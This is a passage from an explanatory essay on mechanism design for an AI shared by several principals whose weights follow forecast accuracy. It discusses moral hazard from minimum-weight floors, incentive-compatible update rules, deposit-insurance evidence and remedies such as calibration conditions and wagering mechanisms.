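Someone insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. When weight follows accuracy, every principal has a reason to forecast well. Critch criticised the stock market but granted to Filan that rewarding good predictions gives people an incentive to get better at predicting. A minimum weight limits how much influence a principal can lose by forecasting badly, so it weakens that incentive.

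### What is it worth to find out?

Take the finely divided cake again, with equal starting weights and logarithmic utility. Alice thinks the chance of red is 90%, Bob thinks it is 10%, and Alice is right. Before the AI starts, Bob could ask how the baker chooses colours and learn the true chance. He and Alice would then agree, the weights would stay equal, and his log share would be ln(0.5), or −0.693. If he doesn't ask, he gets a tenth of a red cake and nine tenths of a green one. By the true probabilities, his expected log share is

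0.9 × ln(0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.9) ≈ −2.083.

Learning is therefore worth 1.39 nats to him, which is as good as quadrupling his share.

With a floor of 0.2 for each side, Bob gets 0.2 of a red cake and 0.8 of a green one if he stays ignorant. Learning is then worth only 0.78 nats. With a floor of 0.4, learning is worth 0.18 nats, about as much as a 20% larger share.

Bob can't do this calculation because he doesn't know the true probabilities. If he is certain that the chance of red is 10%, he expects any investigation to confirm it. He therefore sees no value in checking, with or without a floor, so a floor can't make him less careful.

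Moral hazard therefore arises only when a principal has some doubt about his own view. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice is right, but will keep forecasting 10% until he checks. Checking is then worth a tenth of the figures above: 0.139 nats with no floor, 0.078 with a floor of 0.2 and 0.018 with a floor of 0.4.

He could also express his doubt by forecasting 18%, the average of the two views weighted by the probability he gives each. With no floor, this hedge is worth 0.084 nats to him, because it gets him a sixth of a red cake instead of a tenth. With a floor of 0.2, it is worth nothing, since both forecasts lead to the same shares. So a floor can discourage a principal from admitting doubt as well as from doing research.

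### Gambling at the floor

Suppose the floor is 0.1, the AI carries the raised weights forward, and Bob is at the floor. Alice forecasts a 60% chance of "yes" for today's observation, and Bob believes the chance is 40%. If he reports 40%, a "no" lifts his weight to 0.14 and a "yes" leaves it at 0.1. If he instead claims that "yes" is impossible, a "no" lifts his weight to 0.22 and a "yes" still leaves it at 0.1, so the false claim never leaves him with less weight than the honest report.

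Bob would gain from this bluff even if he learned that Alice was right. Agreeing with her would keep his weight at 0.1, while claiming that "yes" is impossible would give him a 40% chance of more than doubling it.

Bob may be tempted to exaggerate even when his weight is above the floor. If his utility is logarithmic and he looks only one observation ahead, claiming certainty beats honesty whenever his weight is below about 0.22. Risk aversion makes him more careful at higher weights. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) mention a related result by Lindbeck and Weibull that when agents can't be charged for losses, risk aversion weakens the resulting imbalance between bonuses and penalties. Risk aversion doesn't help at the floor, because the gamble has no bad outcome for Bob there.

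Forecasting contests create a similar temptation when only the top scorer wins. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that entrants can then have reason to submit predictions that differ substantially from what they believe.

### False claims that cost nothing

If the AI keeps a separate Bayesian record and the odds against Bob are thousands to one, bluffing won't gain him any weight soon, but it won't lose him any either. The AI still uses his stated beliefs when it acts for him.

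In the earlier example, a well costs Alice 10 units and is worth 20 to Bob if there is water. With Bob at a floor of 0.4, the AI digs if he reports a chance of water above 75%. If he really thinks the chance is 50% but claims 90%, he gets a well worth an expected 10 units to him at Alice's expense. If the well is dry, his record gets worse but his weight stays at 0.4. Without a floor, a dry well would have left the ratio of his weight to Alice's at one fifth of what it would have been after an honest forecast.

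### Leaving the research to others

A principal can also rely on other people's forecasting. Suppose the AI plans with a pooled forecast and produces 100 units, which it divides between two principals by weight. A survey to improve the forecast would use 6 units and raise output to 110. With fixed, equal weights, whoever supplies the 6 units gets only 5 back, so neither principal does, although together they would gain 4.

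If the survey also gave its sponsor one extra percentage point of weight, paying for it would be worthwhile. A small link between accuracy and weight can therefore be enough to get a sponsor to pay, and a floor of one half removes that link. Free-riding matters less when weights are unequal. If Alice has 0.9 of the weight, she gains 9 units from the survey and pays for it herself, while Bob gains 1 unit without paying.

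Bob can even keep his weight constant by copying Alice's forecasts, but then the AI loses any chance of their errors canceling out.

### When does an honest forecast pay?

Even without a minimum weight, principals may have reasons to misstate their beliefs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who care about their weights. After each event, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a number that depends on the expert's forecast and the outcome. It proves that experts who want to maximize their expected weight will be honest exactly when this multiplier is a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts get the highest expected score by stating their true beliefs.

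A multiplier based on squared error passes this test, but one based on absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, does not. Under absolute error, an expert who believes the chance of rain is 49% does best by forecasting 0%, and one who believes it is 51% does best by forecasting 100%.

For a yes-or-no event, the multiplier in Bayes' rule equals one minus the absolute error. So a principal who wanted to maximize their expected weight before rescaling would always claim certainty.

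Such claims can make predictions much less accurate. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study an algorithm that predicts whichever outcome has more weight behind it, and they measure its mistakes by absolute error. In the long run, its loss is at most about twice the best expert's if the experts are honest, but can be four times the best expert's if they are selfish and the algorithm uses the standard update. An honest update based on the spherical scoring rule lowers that limit to about 3.4 times. These are worst cases, but the honest updates also did substantially better than the standard one in their simulations.

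However, principals care about their share of the total weight, and rescaling changes their incentives. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where one expert believes an event has a 50% chance and at least two others forecast 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by forecasting more than 50%, even under a standard update based on squared error.

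The same thing happens with the finely divided cake. If Alice reports honestly and there is no floor, Bob does best by claiming that the chance of red is about 37%, though he believes it is 10%. This slightly reduces his share of a green cake but nearly triples his share of a red one, which raises his expected log share from −0.325 to −0.256. A floor therefore adds to a problem that the Bayesian update already has.

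Freeman and colleagues propose a different update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)).

The average counts each expert's loss in proportion to its weight, and the step size η is at most one half. An expert's new weight falls linearly as its own loss rises. If the loss is proper, such as squared error, an expert who wants to maximize its expected next weight therefore forecasts honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes restricting algorithms to updates that are linear in the loss as a simple way to keep experts honest.

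This rule makes the bets smaller. With squared error and the largest step size, a red cake would cut Bob's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 rather than to 0.1. But the rule doesn't prevent collapse. In the daily forecasts example, Bob's weight would still shrink by about 0.025 nats a day once it was small, compared with 0.081 under Bayes' rule.

Freeman and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. They drew groups of forecasters from the 302 people, out of 15,702 participants, who predicted all 267 games of the 2018–2019 season. The honest update did almost exactly as well as the multiplicative update it most resembles, but worse than the exponential weighting that is best for squared error. All the algorithms received the same forecasts, so the test measures how much accuracy is lost by using an honest rule, but not how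 much would be lost under the other rules if forecasters lied.

The guarantee also covers only experts who think no further than the next round, although those who plan further ahead could gain very little in Freeman and colleagues' examples. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extend the guarantee to experts who plan ahead. Their algorithm selects one expert at a time, using random noise and past losses, and honesty gives each expert the best chance of selection in every future round. Its average regret still shrinks towards zero. They argue that experts who needn't plan their lies can put that effort into forming better beliefs. However, their proof doesn't cover a principal who learns from one day about the next, because it requires each expert to treat the rounds as independent.

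Risk aversion can also lead people to misreport their beliefs. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay depends on squared error. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 50% pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers. Liu and Saona show how a designer who knows the analyst's risk aversion can adjust the payments to restore honesty.

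All these experts care only about their weights or payments. Bob also cares about what the AI does with his forecast, so none of the rules would stop him from exaggerating the chance of water under his field.

### Evidence from insured banks

Deposit insurance is a similar, well-studied guarantee. If a government promises to repay depositors when a bank fails, they have less reason to ask how the bank invests their money, and the bank can take more risks without losing customers.

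In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (2002), Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where governments had deregulated bank interest rates and where institutions were weak. It was also stronger where the insurance covered more, where the scheme had a fund behind it, and where the government rather than the private sector ran it.

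Governments choose whether to insure deposits, so a comparison between countries can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment could. The study also measures crises rather than effort, and a bank can expand its risks in ways that a principal who makes one forecast a day can't. The parallel is closest for a company or state whose shareholders or citizens would otherwise ask why its forecasts kept reducing its influence. For such principals, the most useful results are those on coverage and institutions, which suggest limiting the guarantee and having someone independent check on whoever benefits from it.

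Deposit insurance is also meant to stop bank runs, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and a simple count of crises can hide this benefit. Theories make conflicting predictions about the effect of insurance, so *Banking instability and deposit insurance* separates instability that begins with a run from other kinds. A shared AI could face something like a run if principals who expected to lose their influence withdrew their data and equipment while they still had some bargaining power.

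### What protection can add

A guarantee may bring in principals who would otherwise stay out, such as a government that can't risk leaving its citizens with nothing. It may also keep them contributing. With a weight of 0.0003 and no floor, Bob has little to gain from better forecasts. If he starts agreeing with Alice, his weight stays the same. Losing nearly all influence can make a principal as careless as a guarantee would, and it may also leave the principal unable to pay for research.

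Protecting Alice can also make Bob more willing to share what he knows. Suppose Bob is now right about the cake, Alice is wrong, and he has evidence that would convince her. If he shows it to her, they split the cake equally, but if he keeps it secret, he expects to win weight from her. The table compares his gain from secrecy with the value of learning in the earlier case, where he was wrong.

| Floor for each side | Value of learning when Bob is wrong, in nats | Gain from secrecy when Bob is right, in nats |
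|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A floor of 0.2 removes 44% of the value of learning but only 10% of the gain from secrecy. If sharing the evidence would make the cake 20% bigger, which is worth 0.18 nats to each of them, Bob would share it at a floor of 0.4 but not at 0.3. However, a floor of 0.4 would also remove most of his reason to learn anything, so rewarding disclosure directly is likely to do less harm.

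### Leaving something to lose

A low floor preserves much of the incentive to be accurate, especially when an AI runs for a long time. In the running example, with a new cake each day and no floor, Bob's mistaken forecasts typically leave him 7.4 nats per cake worse off after 100 days than he would be with an equal share. With a floor of 0.1 and a separate record, the loss is 1.6 nats. That is still equivalent to losing 80% of his share, so he has good reason to check his forecasts if he has any doubt about them. But a low floor doesn't remove the temptation to gamble once his weight has fallen to it.

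The principals could make the floor depend on calibration, meaning that events a principal calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. For example, Bob might lose his floor if the number of "yes" observations over 100 days differs by more than 15 from the number his forecasts imply. If he forecasts 40% and the true frequency is 60%, he has about an 82% chance of losing the floor. If his forecast is correct, the chance is less than 1%. Anyone who repeatedly claims that "yes" is impossible will lose the floor quickly.

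Calibration is a weak test of effort, however, because a principal who forecasts the long-run frequency every day will pass without doing any research. The condition also removes the floor from a principal who is sincerely wrong, and he may be the person it was meant to protect. Lowering his floor from 0.2 to 0.1 would be a milder penalty than removing it.

**Disclosure conditions.** The contract could instead let each principal keep his floor only if he shares his data and explains his methods. He then keeps his protection if he is honestly mistaken, and the others can correct him. The contract could also require him to commission an outside check of his forecasts every year. This is one of the few measures that would work on Bob if he is certain he is right, because he would pay for the check to keep his floor even though he sees no value in it. The main difficulty is that it is hard to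 prove what a principal has held back.

**Partial protection.** Freeman and colleagues have a version of their algorithm that mixes the weights experts have earned with an equal share for everyone. They point out that this doesn't affect incentives, because no expert can change the equal part. For two principals, the AI could use

final weight = 0.75 × earned weight + 0.125.

After a red cake, the mixture turns Bob's earned Bayesian weight of 0.1 into a final weight of 0.2, the same as he would have under a floor of 0.2. If he had claimed that red was impossible, his final weight would be 0.125 under the mixture but still 0.2 under the floor. The mixture therefore still penalizes overconfidence. This penalty fades once his earned weight is close to zero, so a designer might combine the mixture with some discounting of old evidence.

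**Rewards other than influence.** The AI could also reward accuracy with money or computing time and leave the priorities unchanged. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) does this for surveys that ask people how much they value a product. The standard procedure can perform poorly when working out that value takes effort, so the paper's version also asks people to predict the average answer and pays a bonus for accuracy.

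Liu and Saona note that a rule that encourages honest reporting may still offer too small a reward to justify the research. Suppose Bob thinks a colour has a 50% chance of coming up, and could learn whether the true chance is 10% or 90%, each equally likely. If he is risk-neutral and his reward is one minus the squared error, learning raises his expected reward from 0.75 to 0.91. If he instead gets 1 when the colour he says is more likely comes up and 0 otherwise, learning raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. This simpler rule gives him two and a half times the incentive to investigate, but no reason to report an exact probability.

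Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, pay language models for accuracy and let them choose how much their forecasts count. Each model reports a forecast and a wager, and the wagers serve as weights in the pooled forecast. The payout is

wager × (own score − a baseline set by the others − c × wager),

where c is a positive constant. Honest forecasts maximise the expected payout, and the best wager is proportional to how much a model expects to beat the baseline. On question-answering and forecasting tests, the method matched the accuracy of centrally trained ways of combining models.

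A model that wagers nothing receives no payout whatever it forecasts, so it has no incentive to be accurate. The guarantees also assume that forecasters care only about the payout. Bob would wager too much if he were overconfident, and he might accept the losses if he wanted influence for its own sake. The method therefore suits weighting forecasts better than weighting priorities.

Payments would also have to be large to stop Bob from misleading the AI about the well. Suppose a later survey checks for water whatever the AI decides, and Bob is paid less the larger the squared error of his estimate. He believes the chance of water is 50% and needs to claim just over 75% to get the well, which is worth an expected 10 units to him. The false claim costs him an average of 6.25% of the maximum payment, so the maximum would have to be at least 160 units, eight times what the well is worth to him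 if it has water. Having a neutral surveyor estimate the chance before the AI digs would be cheaper.
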